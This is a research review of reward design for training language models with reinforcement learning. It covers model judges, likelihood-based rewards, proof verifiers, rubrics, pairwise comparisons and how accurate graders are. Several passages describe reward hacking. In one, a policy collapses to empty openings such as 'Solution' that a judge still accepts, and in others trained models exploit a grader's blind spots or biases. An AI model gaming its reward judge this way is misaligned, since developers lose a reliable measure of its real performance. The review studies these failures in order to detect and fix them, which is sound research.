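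The advantage over rules was smaller on outside benchmarks. With RLOO, a third training algorithm, the judge's soft scores beat rule-based matching by 3.7 points on the exam questions, 2.3 points on three general benchmarks and 1.0 point on five mathematical ones. Some drop is natural on unfamiliar questions, but it leaves the size of the real gain uncertain. The gain also depended on which model was trained. DeepSeek-Math-7B, used instead of a Qwen model, reached 40.6% on school mathematics when trained with the small judge's soft scores and 49.3% with rule-based matching.

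The reference answers to the exam questions averaged about four words. Su and colleagues also tried two datasets with longer references, written by web users and by language models. Under GRPO, the trained judge beat rule-based matching by about 16 points on both. But they compared the judges with people only on the exam questions, so the judges' reliability on longer references is unknown.

### Rewarding the probability of the reference

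A developer can also do without a judge. If a piece of reasoning is good, the right answer should look more probable to the policy after that reasoning than before it. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, turned this idea into a reward. The policy writes its reasoning and an answer. The training software replaces the answer with the reference, feeds the text back to the policy, and records the probability p that the policy assigns to each of the reference's n tokens. It does the same without the reasoning, and the reward is the improvement:

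r = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n

reward = r − r₀, or 0 if that is negative

Here r₀ is the average without any reasoning. If the three tokens of a reference get probabilities of 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, then r is 0.55. If r₀ is 0.40, the reward is 0.15.

VeriFree, another method from 2025, instead multiplies the probabilities, which gives the probability of the whole reference. But a product is very sensitive to single tokens. Yu and colleagues point out that if the first probability in the example were 0.01 instead of 0.05, the product would be five times smaller, while the average would only fall from 0.55 to 0.54. One unexpected synonym can therefore ruin the score of good reasoning. VeriFree reduces this problem by leaving out references longer than about seven tokens. When Yu and colleagues used the product in their own method, the score on TheoremQA, a set of problems that require applying theorems,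 fell from 55.4 to 33.5.

They trained on 77,000 questions from outside mathematics. The table shows average scores on four general benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | Rule-based reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 24.3 | 32.4 | 33.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 40.5 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.9 | 54.7 | 56.1 |

For Gemma and Qwen, most of the gain came simply from doing reinforcement learning on these questions, and the new reward added 1.4 points. A rival method with a specially trained judge scored 54.8 with Qwen. The probability reward therefore seems at least as good as a small judge, and it needs no second model.

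Yu and colleagues also had people mark several responses to each of 100 questions as right or wrong, then calculated how often each reward ranked a right response above a wrong one. On general questions, rule-based matching did so 61% of the time and the trained judge 69%, where chance is 50%. The probability reward did better than both, even with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. But most of the benchmarks have short or multiple-choice answers, so these results provide little evidence about essays or proofs.

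Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, tried longer references. Their method, JEPO, aims to raise the probability that the policy reaches the reference, averaged over all the reasoning it might write. This average is hard to optimise directly, so they used Jensen's inequality, which supplies a lower bound:

log(average of P(reference | reasoning)) ≥ average of log P(reference | reasoning)

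Suppose the reference has probability 0.5 after one attempt at reasoning and 0.02 after another. The left side is the log of the average probability, log 0.26, or −1.35. The right side is the average of the two logs, or −2.30. Training raises the right side, which can never exceed the left. Averaging the probabilities over several attempts before taking the logarithm brings the bound closer to the true value, and this version also worked better in practice. Each update reinforces reasoning that made the reference more probable and trains the policy to write the reference after that reasoning, as ordinary supervised training would.

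On MATH, a set of competition problems, JEPO roughly matched reinforcement learning that used a program to check answers. On Numina, a harder collection, the program could not check at least 40% of the training answers, some of which are whole logical statements. When a judge helped grade the test, JEPO did slightly better on Numina than training with the program alone. A method that combined the two, using JEPO only when none of the policy's attempts passed the program's check, did well on every measure.

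The evidence on proofs is much weaker. Tang and colleagues measured the probability that the trained models assigned to the reference proofs in a test set, but did not grade any proofs the models wrote. JEPO beat supervised fine-tuning on this measure, but it levelled off at a worse value when its supervised part was removed. The models got better at predicting reference proofs, but the experiment doesn't show whether they got better at proving theorems.

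### When one reference stands for many good answers

The likelihood of the reference answer is a poor measure of accuracy when a correct answer can differ from the reference. Training with the checking program on Numina raised accuracy but did not make the reference answers more probable. Tang and colleagues explain that the program accepts any equivalent expression, so a policy can improve by writing correct answers in another form.

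The opposite failure is more worrying for training. Suppose two pieces of reasoning lead to these outcomes:

| Reasoning | Writes the reference | Writes another right answer | Writes a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Doubtful | 20% | 10% | 70% |

The sound reasoning leads to a right answer 90% of the time and the doubtful reasoning 30% of the time. But VeriFree's reward is four times higher for the doubtful reasoning, because it counts only the reference answer and not other correct answers.

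This would happen often in software. The reference for a bug fix might be the patch the project's maintainers accepted, but other good patches could put the fix in a different function or use different names. A likelihood reward favours reasoning that helps the policy predict what the maintainers wrote, including their arbitrary choices. A reward based on tests would at least give credit to a different patch that works.

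Longer references add a numerical problem. According to *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), the probability of reproducing a long answer exactly is tiny, and a policy learns nothing from VeriFree's reward if it starts with almost no chance of producing the reference. The logarithm of the probability remains usable, and *GeneralThinker* (2026) adopts it as a reward. This solves the numerical problem, but a correct answer that differs from the reference still gets no credit.

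*Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial remedy by scoring the reasoning against several equivalent references and keeping the best result. That works if someone can list the equivalents, as with 1/2 and 0.5, but nobody can list every good proof or patch. A judge handles paraphrases better, but it can also be strict. Su and colleagues told their judge to require the final answer to match the reference exactly, so a valid alternative would probably fail. Developers can also write a rubric from the reference, which allows a wider range of answers.

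Tang and colleagues describe work by Gurung and Lapata that applies likelihood rewards to long stories, rewarding reasoning that makes an existing text more probable. That text is only one of many good continuations, so the reward measures how well the policy predicts what the author wrote. This may teach the policy something about how stories develop, but an excellent chapter could score badly because it is surprising.

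### Training a model to grade proofs

Proof assistants such as Lean can check a proof with certainty, but only if it is written in a formal language. A mathematician can find the gap in an unfamiliar proof without having seen another proof of the same theorem. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, wanted a reward for proofs in ordinary language, so they trained a judge to check them the way a mathematician does.

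They collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a language model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The judge learned by reinforcement learning to describe a proof's problems and then score it. For responses in the required format, its reward was

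1 − |judge's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, a judge that gives a fatally flawed proof a 0 gets the full reward even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. The researchers therefore had mathematicians rate whether the problems in the judge's analyses were real and justified the score, and trained another model, called a meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. They then multiplied the judge's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score earned little if the reasons were invented. The average rating of the judge's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier itself produced these ratings, so part of the rise may have come from the judge learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier overrates.

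The policy that writes the proofs must also assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is high when the score the policy gives its own proof agrees with the judge's and its stated reasons are sound. A policy that writes a perfect proof and rates it perfect gets a reward of 1. One that writes a seriously flawed proof gets 0.24 if it explains the flaw accurately and 0 if it claims the proof is correct. For a proof with minor errors, an honest assessment gets 0.62 and a claim of perfection gets at most 0.50. The policy therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it submits the proof, and the next most by admitting them.

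As the policy improved, its mistakes became subtler and took the mathematicians longer to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. For each new proof, the judge writes many independent analyses, and the meta-verifier votes several times on whether each reported problem is real. If it confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no reported problem, the proof gets 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to an expert. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. They report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

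Experts graded the final model's best proofs from three contests:

| Contest | Problems solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6, with partial credit on another | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for undergraduates | 11 of 12, with minor errors in the other | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human contestant scored 90. These results took an extensive search. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs and assessed each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 assessments before any revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 assessments.

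This is the strongest evidence in the group, because people checked the proofs that the model's own grading had ranked highest. The fully solved problems were the ones whose proofs passed every assessment, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its work. If training had mainly taught the policy to fool the judge, the top-ranked proofs should have looked convincing but been wrong. Shao and colleagues did not report the same search with a model trained only on final answers, so the results do not show how much the proof reward contributed. They also found that the model's single attempts beat those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but they graded those attempts with their own judge, and only their model had trained against it.

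*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how to train Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, for olympiad mathematics. Its acknowledgements list five people who helped grade proofs, so the project also involved human graders.

### Objections that others can check

DeepSeekMath-V2 extends RLVR to tasks without a reference answer, but it relies on a special feature of proofs. Although finding an error may take hours, mathematicians can usually agree that a step is false once someone has pointed it out. That agreement gave the meta-verifier a definite target to learn and allowed automatic labels to replace expert ones.

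Some criticisms of software can also be checked directly. If a reviewer objects that a patch crashes on an empty list, anyone can run it on one. But experienced engineers may disagree about whether a patch that adds a layer of abstraction will make the program harder to change. The voting procedure would still label that patch, because copies of one model can agree when experts do not. Training would then teach the policy that model's design preferences.

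## Experiments with rubrics and pairwise comparisons

Some tasks have no reference answer, and experts may disagree about what counts as an error. A developer can still give the judge a rubric, or ask it only which of two responses is better. Training on each kind of reward has raised benchmark scores, mostly in medicine and creative writing. Language models assigned most of those scores, so their reliability depends on which model did the grading and whether people agreed with it.

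### From a rubric to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave every prompt its own rubric. Two OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical questions and o3-mini for about 20,000 science questions. Given a question and a reference answer, the model listed criteria that a judge could check one at a time without expert knowledge. It labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. Pitfalls were worded positively in the training rubric ("the response avoids misinformation"), so a response earned credit for avoiding them. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

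In the weighted-sum version of the reward, the judge marks each criterion c as 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, the weights add up to 2.9, and a response that misses only the important one scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76. If a rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it, the formula gives the ordinary RLVR reward.

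With a weighted sum, a response can make up for a serious failure with minor successes. In one published example, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the standard formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents), three important criteria, one optional criterion and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. A detailed answer that recommends the wrong dose but meets every other criterion scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A terse answer that only meets the two essential criteria and avoids the pitfall scores 2.9/5.3, or 0.55. If the policy wrote both answers in the same group, GRPO would favour the one with the wrong dose.

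In the single-score version, the judge reads the response beside the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the training software rescales to between 0 and 1. Because there are no fixed weights, the judge can treat a wrong dose as disqualifying, but nobody can see exactly how it combined the criteria. This version gave better results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

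### Results in medicine

The policy in these experiments was Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. It wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged them. To compare rubrics from different sources, Gunjal and colleagues turned to HealthBench, because physicians had already written criteria for its 5,000 conversations. They trained on 3,500 of these conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

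| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised training on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10, beside a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Single score with a rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Single score with a rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Single score with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics helped both with and without a reference. A rubric written without a reference improved on the plain rating by 8.1 points, even though it added no new expert knowledge. A rubric written from a reference improved on the rating that used the same reference directly by 4.2 points. Breaking quality into separate criteria therefore seems to help the judge use the information it already has.

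The smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the rating with a reference, but the gap is 0.3 points on 1,000 conversations. The model-written rubrics beat the physicians' by only 1.1 points. Another run with what appears to be the same kind of rubric scored 37.2%, so differences of about a point may well be due to chance. In that set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, so there is little reason to think that careful weighting matters.

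If model-written rubrics are as good as physicians' rubrics, they remove a large expense. Experts are still needed, though, because the best model-written rubrics depended on good reference answers.

The choice of grader is a bigger problem. In the main comparison of training methods, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the trained models, so exploiting the grader's errors could also have raised the test scores, as with Su and colleagues' exam questions. The physicians' criteria limit this danger by tying the grader to specific facts and advice. Gunjal and colleagues also tested the models trained on science questions on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that require little subjective judgment to grade. Rubric training beat training on the plain rating there by up to 7% in relative terms. This is independent evidence that the policy learned some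 science, but it is little evidence of the quality of a long answer to a patient.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate process to write rubrics. Several language models first draft criteria for a question after reading a sample response and a list of principles for good rubrics. A model then merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, a model reads two of the best available responses and adds criteria that separate exceptional answers from excellent ones. The dataset covers about 110,000 prompts, with more than 30 criteria per prompt on average in medicine and writing. Even a model with 235 billion parameters scores only about 0.6 on these rubrics, which leaves room for a policy to improve.

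Reinforcement learning with the rubrics raised Qwen3-14B's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 66.2. The starting model had not yet learned to act as an assistant, so the official chat version, which scored 46.7, is a fairer baseline. Fine-tuning the model on GPT-5.1's best-scoring answers before reinforcement learning raised the final score to 69.3, slightly above the 67.2 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.

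Most of this gain did not depend on the elaborate procedure. Rubrics that one model wrote from a simple prompt brought the policy to 60.9, and the three stages together added 5.3 points. The comparison with GPT-5 also needs care, because Li and colleagues ran reinforcement learning separately for each domain. Their medical policy therefore specialised in answers that satisfy long lists of medical criteria, which is how HealthBench grades answers. The result shows that rubric training can teach a small model to cover what physicians listed, but a patient might prefer a shorter answer that covers less.

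When Li and colleagues included negative criteria, which penalize mistakes, the HealthBench score after reinforcement learning fell from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to the judge's poor accuracy on such criteria. This would be a serious limitation in software, where much of a reviewer's work is noticing things that should not be there.

The gains were also less consistent in writing. On WritingBench, a broad set of writing tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 76.3 after reinforcement learning with rubrics, compared with 63.6 for the official chat version. On a creative-writing benchmark it scored 62.9, below both the chat version's 64.6 and the 66.9 from fine-tuning on GPT-5.1's answers alone. Rubrics probably measure the quality of a report better than that of a story, because a story can meet every criterion and still be dull.

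### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

A judge that compares two stories only has to decide which is better. A judge that scores one story at a time has to decide what a 7 means and apply that standard to thousands of stories, and it may give a 7 to stories of quite different quality. As the policy improves, more stories score near the top of the scale, and when every story in a group gets an 8, the policy learns nothing from that group.

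The simplest pairwise reward is the share of comparisons that a response wins against the others in its group:

reward = comparisons won ÷ (group size − 1)

If a judge ranks eight stories consistently, the best one gets a reward of 7/7, the next 6/7, and so on down to 0. The gaps between rewards are the same whether the stories differ greatly or hardly at all. The average is always 0.5, so the rewards cannot all drift towards the maximum as absolute scores can. A pairwise judge would also give different rewards to eight patches that all pass their unit tests.

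However, that ranking may be meaningless. If the eight responses are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, the rewards still have a standard deviation of about 0.19, compared with 0.33 under a perfectly consistent ranking. Training would then favor some responses over others even though none is better. Pairwise comparison makes a judge more sensitive to differences in quality, but also to features it is biased toward, such as length.

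Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute, since eight responses require 28 comparisons and sixteen require 120. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer comparisons, from *Writing-Zero* (2025), an earlier paper by much of the same team. The method picks one response at random as an anchor and compares each of the others with it, so a group of eight needs only seven comparisons. *Writing-Zero* used a reward model that its researchers had trained to compare pieces of writing, whereas *Open Rubric System* uses an ordinary language model with written instructions.

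The judge in Open Rubric System first lists how two responses differ, then writes weighted criteria for that pair, following a fixed guideline about what matters and which failures are unacceptable. On each criterion, it scores one response against the other from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program computes the weighted average. Suppose one wedding speech is much funnier than another but slightly less organised. If humour has a weight of 3 and organisation a weight of 2, the funnier speech scores (3 × 2 − 2 × 1) ÷ 5, or 0.8. Requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit, add to the reward or subtract from it separately.

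Jia and colleagues tested whether a judge is more accurate when it compares responses than when it scores them singly, using the same principles for both. Comparison raised average accuracy from 86.1% to 89.4% on four benchmarks of labelled preferences, and from 76.2% to 82.3% on a set of Chinese conversations covering more than 40 kinds of request. The judge was also more accurate when it wrote the criteria after seeing both responses. When it had to write them from the prompt alone, its accuracy on the Chinese set was 75.5%.

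They then trained the same policy on the same data with three different rewards:

| Benchmark | Reward model | Rubric, single responses | Rubric, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions at once) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
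| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Comparisons gave the best average, but the improvement was uneven. JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing rather than how well it writes, accounted for 10.6 of the 14.7 points that the policy gained over the reward model across the five benchmarks. Most of the rest came from following many instructions at once. The experiment is a good controlled comparison of rewards, but it offers little direct evidence that the policy's own open-ended writing improved.

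Grading also took a lot of compute. The judge ran on 128 graphics processors, and grading took 45% of the time in each training step, more than generating the responses did. A program that checks numerical answers uses almost no compute by comparison.

*Tournament Style RL* compares responses with outside references instead of with one another. Before training, the researchers collect a small set of answers of varying quality and rank them. The judge compares each new response with every answer in the set, and the reward is the share of comparisons the response wins. Because the references never change, a given win rate means the same thing throughout training. One mistaken verdict has a limited effect because the reward depends on several comparisons.

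The two designs have opposite weaknesses. With fixed references, a policy that learns to beat all of them gets the maximum reward for every response and stops learning. If the judge has a blind spot, the policy can also exploit it against the same references for the whole run. With comparison within the group, the responses cannot all get the maximum reward, but the average reward for the eight stories is always 0.5, so it does not show whether the whole group is getting better or worse.

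### Adding criteria one at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) combined pairwise comparison with a rubric that grows during training. Their method uses no human labels and no judge stronger than the policy. It depends on the idea that a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes, which they call the generation–verification gap.

They first checked that the gap exists. Qwen3-4B wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, even when Qwen3-4B had only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for a model with twice as many parameters.

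The size of the gap depends on two things. If a model writes two responses and keeps the one the judge prefers, the expected improvement in true quality is

improvement = average quality difference × (judge's accuracy − 1/2)

where the judge's accuracy counts for more on pairs that differ more. If two stories differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, the improvement is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Motwani and colleagues prove that under an idealised form of reinforcement learning with win rates as the reward, a sufficiently small update raises true quality in proportion to this number.

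The formula also shows how self-improvement can end. If the policy's stories become too similar, the average difference approaches zero. If the judge can no longer tell good stories from bad ones, its accuracy falls to 1/2. If the policy finds a style that the judge wrongly prefers, accuracy falls below 1/2 and training makes the stories worse. The proof covers only the policy's next small step and assumes that the judge is still better than chance on the stories the policy writes at that point. It does not guarantee that a frozen judge will stay better than chance for a thousand steps.

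Their training method is meant to delay all three outcomes. The judge is a frozen copy of the starting model. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories, and the judge compares all the pairs on one criterion at a time. Training starts with one criterion, whether the story follows the prompt. Every 100 steps, the method adds another, such as a coherent plot, believable characters or originality, up to 13. The newest criterion has half the weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

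At step 450, for example, five criteria are active. The newest has a weight of 0.5, and the other four have 0.125 each. A story that wins six of its seven comparisons on the newest criterion, and three of seven on each of the others, gets a reward of 0.5 × 6/7 + 0.5 × 3/7, or 0.64. With equal weights, it would get 0.51. Training therefore strongly favors improvement on the newest criterion, though doing worse on the old ones still lowers the reward.

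Motwani and colleagues chose 100 steps because, in runs with only one criterion, overall story quality rose until about that point and then declined, even though the stories kept improving on that criterion. They also argue for judging criteria separately, because a story with weak dialogue can still win an overall comparison, and training then reinforces the weak dialogue too. With 13 equally important criteria and closely matched stories, an overall comparison carries only about 1/169 as much information about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone.

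They trained Qwen3-4B for 1,300 steps on 200 prompts and tested variants with and without each part of the method. The table gives the share of comparisons with the untrained model that each variant won, with GPT-5.2 as judge:

| Reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Whole rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | 61.4% |
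| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | 69.3% |

In creative writing, most of the benefit came from the comparisons. Adding criteria gradually contributed another 4.3 points on one benchmark and 1.1 on the other, less than the variation between three runs that introduced the criteria in random orders. Those runs did at least as well as the planned order on FictionBench, winning 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0%, but won 51.4%, 62.1% and 72.1% on Creative Writing v3. The growing rubric may still help in longer runs by keeping the stories varied. The policy trained with it retained 93% of its initial entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its output is, compared with 73% for the policy trained on absolute scores with the whole rubric.

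GPT-5.2 was not used in training, so these results avoid the problem of using the same model for training and judging. The trained model did less well with other judges. On Creative Writing v3, DeepSeek V3.2 preferred its stories 65.4% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 59.2%. When Claude scored the stories individually, it gave the trained model 40.0 and the untrained one 40.8. Training raised Qwen3-4B's win rate against the untrained 8-billion-parameter version on FictionBench from 12.1% to 40.0%, so the larger model was still better.

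Motwani and colleagues also applied the method to HealthBench, with 13 general criteria such as factual correctness, completeness and recognition of emergencies. They added a new criterion every 50 steps and report these improvements over the untrained model:

| Reward | All of HealthBench | Criteria that several physicians had validated |
|---|---|---|
| Whole general rubric, absolute scores | 8.26% | 7.53% |
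| Separate rubric for each prompt | 13.52% | 10.52% |
| Growing general rubric, absolute scores | 13.40% | 23.87% |
| Growing general rubric, comparisons | 14.60% | 25.38% |

Here the growing rubric produced most of the gain, and comparisons added little. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria are easier to check, so a judge can score them reliably without comparing two responses. A judge can check a single answer for a list of side effects, but it has more trouble rating a plot without another to compare it with.

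The result also complicates the conclusion of Gunjal and colleagues that effective training needs a rubric for each prompt. They found that a generic list of four criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, worked worse than prompt-specific rubrics. The 13 criteria here were more specific, and Motwani and colleagues drew them partly from HealthBench's own rubrics. A general rubric may therefore be enough if its author already knows what good answers in the field have in common, but its advantage could shrink on a test with different priorities.

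### What people judged

Motwani and colleagues also had three annotators, all native English speakers with professional creative writing experience, each compare 500 pairs of stories from the trained and untrained models. The annotators did not know which model had written which story, and the order was random. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. With 500 pairs, sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so this is well above the 50% expected by chance. The preference was weakest for coherence, at 61.5%, and the annotators did not systematically favour longer stories.

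This is good evidence that a model can improve its fiction by training on its own comparisons. It does not show that the growing rubric caused the improvement, because the annotators never compared the model's stories with those of a model trained on an ordinary rubric. The evidence that the new method is better than the old one comes from the judgments of GPT-5.2 and the other model judges.

The annotators also disagreed fairly often. Any two chose the same story in 77% to 85% of pairs, and all three agreed on 70.8%. A judge could therefore disagree with one professional reader on a fifth of the pairs and still be about as reliable as another.

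*Tournament Style RL* also reports that its method did better than existing ones on four subjective tasks with two different models, and that people who compared the outputs blind agreed. If they saw outputs from models trained with the existing methods, their judgments address the question that the story annotators left unanswered.

| Study | Judge in training | Grader of the results | Part played by people |
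|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, and answer matching on multiple-choice questions | Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria |
| Li and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | Public benchmarks, many with model graders | Human graders checked model verdicts on 940 criteria |
| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Public benchmarks | Preference labels tested the judge |
| *Tournament Style RL* | An automatic judge | Automatic comparisons and people | Blind comparisons of outputs |
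| Motwani and colleagues | Frozen copy of the starting model | Three other language models and people | Blind comparisons of stories with the untrained model's |

Human preference for finished work thus supports the results of two of the five studies, both on tasks where quality is largely a matter of taste. For the medical results, physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, and language models decided whether the trained models' answers met them. Li and colleagues found that models with at least 30 billion parameters agreed well with people on such decisions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 to 0.80, while a seven-billion-parameter model reached 0.58. This supports using the larger models to mark individual criteria. But a physician reading the whole answer might object to something that no criterion mentions, such as a confident recommendation that the patient's history makes dangerous, and the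 HealthBench score would not reflect that objection.

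## Tests of how accurate the graders are

Developers usually check a judge by giving it a fixed set of responses and comparing its verdicts with those of people or a stronger model. This takes much less compute than training a policy with every candidate judge. But it helps them choose a judge only if accuracy on the fixed responses predicts how good the trained policy will be.

### Measuring agreement

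Suppose a judge and a careful engineer each check 100 criteria on a set of patches, such as whether a patch handles an empty list:

| | Engineer: met | Engineer: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 32 | 18 |
| Judge: not met | 8 | 42 |

They agree on 74 of the 100 criteria, so the judge's accuracy is 74%. Precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right, 32/50 or 0.64. Recall is the share of the truly met criteria that the judge recognises, 32/40 or 0.80. F1 combines the two:

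F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.71

The false positive rate is 18/60, or 30%. This is the wrongful acceptance rate b from the theory of noisy rewards.

F1 ignores the 42 correct rejections, so it overrates a lenient judge. A judge that marked everything as met would have an accuracy of only 40% here but an F1 of 0.57. Its Cohen's kappa would be zero, as it is for any judge that does no better than chance. For the judge in the table, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.74 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.48.

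### Credit for empty answers

A judge can agree closely with people on ordinary responses and still accept responses that contain no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens, often just an opening such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept accepting them even though its prompt included the reference answer. The same model graded the exam questions for Su and colleagues.

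The researchers then submitted ten trivial inputs, including a blank space and a colon, as answers to questions from five benchmarks. Every acceptance was an error:

| Judge | Kappa with people on ordinary answers | Trivial inputs accepted, average | Highest rate for one input on one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
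| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained 7B judge of Su and colleagues | 0.91 | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Retrained 7B judge of Zhao and colleagues | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with people almost equally well, but Qwen accepted more than four times as many trivial inputs. Kappa, the measure of agreement, did not reveal this difference because it was calculated from ordinary attempts at the questions. Larger judges did not reliably accept fewer trivial inputs. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's average acceptance rate for these inputs to 50.9%, but raised the 7B model's from 12.6% to 40.4%.

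Retraining fixed the problem. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 model-written solutions down to their first sentences, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to the 160,000 verdicts from Su and colleagues. The new judge almost never accepted the ten inputs, though none had appeared in its training data. However, the researchers could make these examples only because a policy had already exposed the flaw.

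*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports a less obvious form of the same failure in rubric grading. In its example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

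To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that satisfied the criterion and left the general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%. These figures are not overall error rates, because some deletions may have left traces of the required content and the test covers only criteria that had already earned credit. They still weaken the HealthBench results of Gunjal and colleagues, who used GPT-4o-mini both to train their policies and to grade them.

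### Length, tone and familiar style

Older language-model judges often preferred whichever answer came first, and many preferred the longer one. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the standard tests on five models from 2026 and two from 2024. They took pairs in which one answer was known to be better, added an irrelevant cue, and counted how many more verdicts changed than when a judge saw the same prompt twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for the two 2024 models, but at most 6 for the 2026 models.

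The bias towards length has partly reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, whereas all five newer judges tended to switch away from the better answer when it was padded. Training a policy with such a judge could lead it to leave out useful detail. However, most of the five judges tested in *Judging the Judges* (2026) still preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When the longer answer was more complete, all five usually chose it.

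Emotional tone affects the newer judges as much as the older ones. Lukassen and colleagues give the clearest figures for typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

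A bias can also affect the reward without changing these models' verdicts. In four of the tests, the median model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts even though its verdict stayed the same. If a developer used that probability as a soft score, the shift would carry over into the policy's reward, and GRPO could amplify it.

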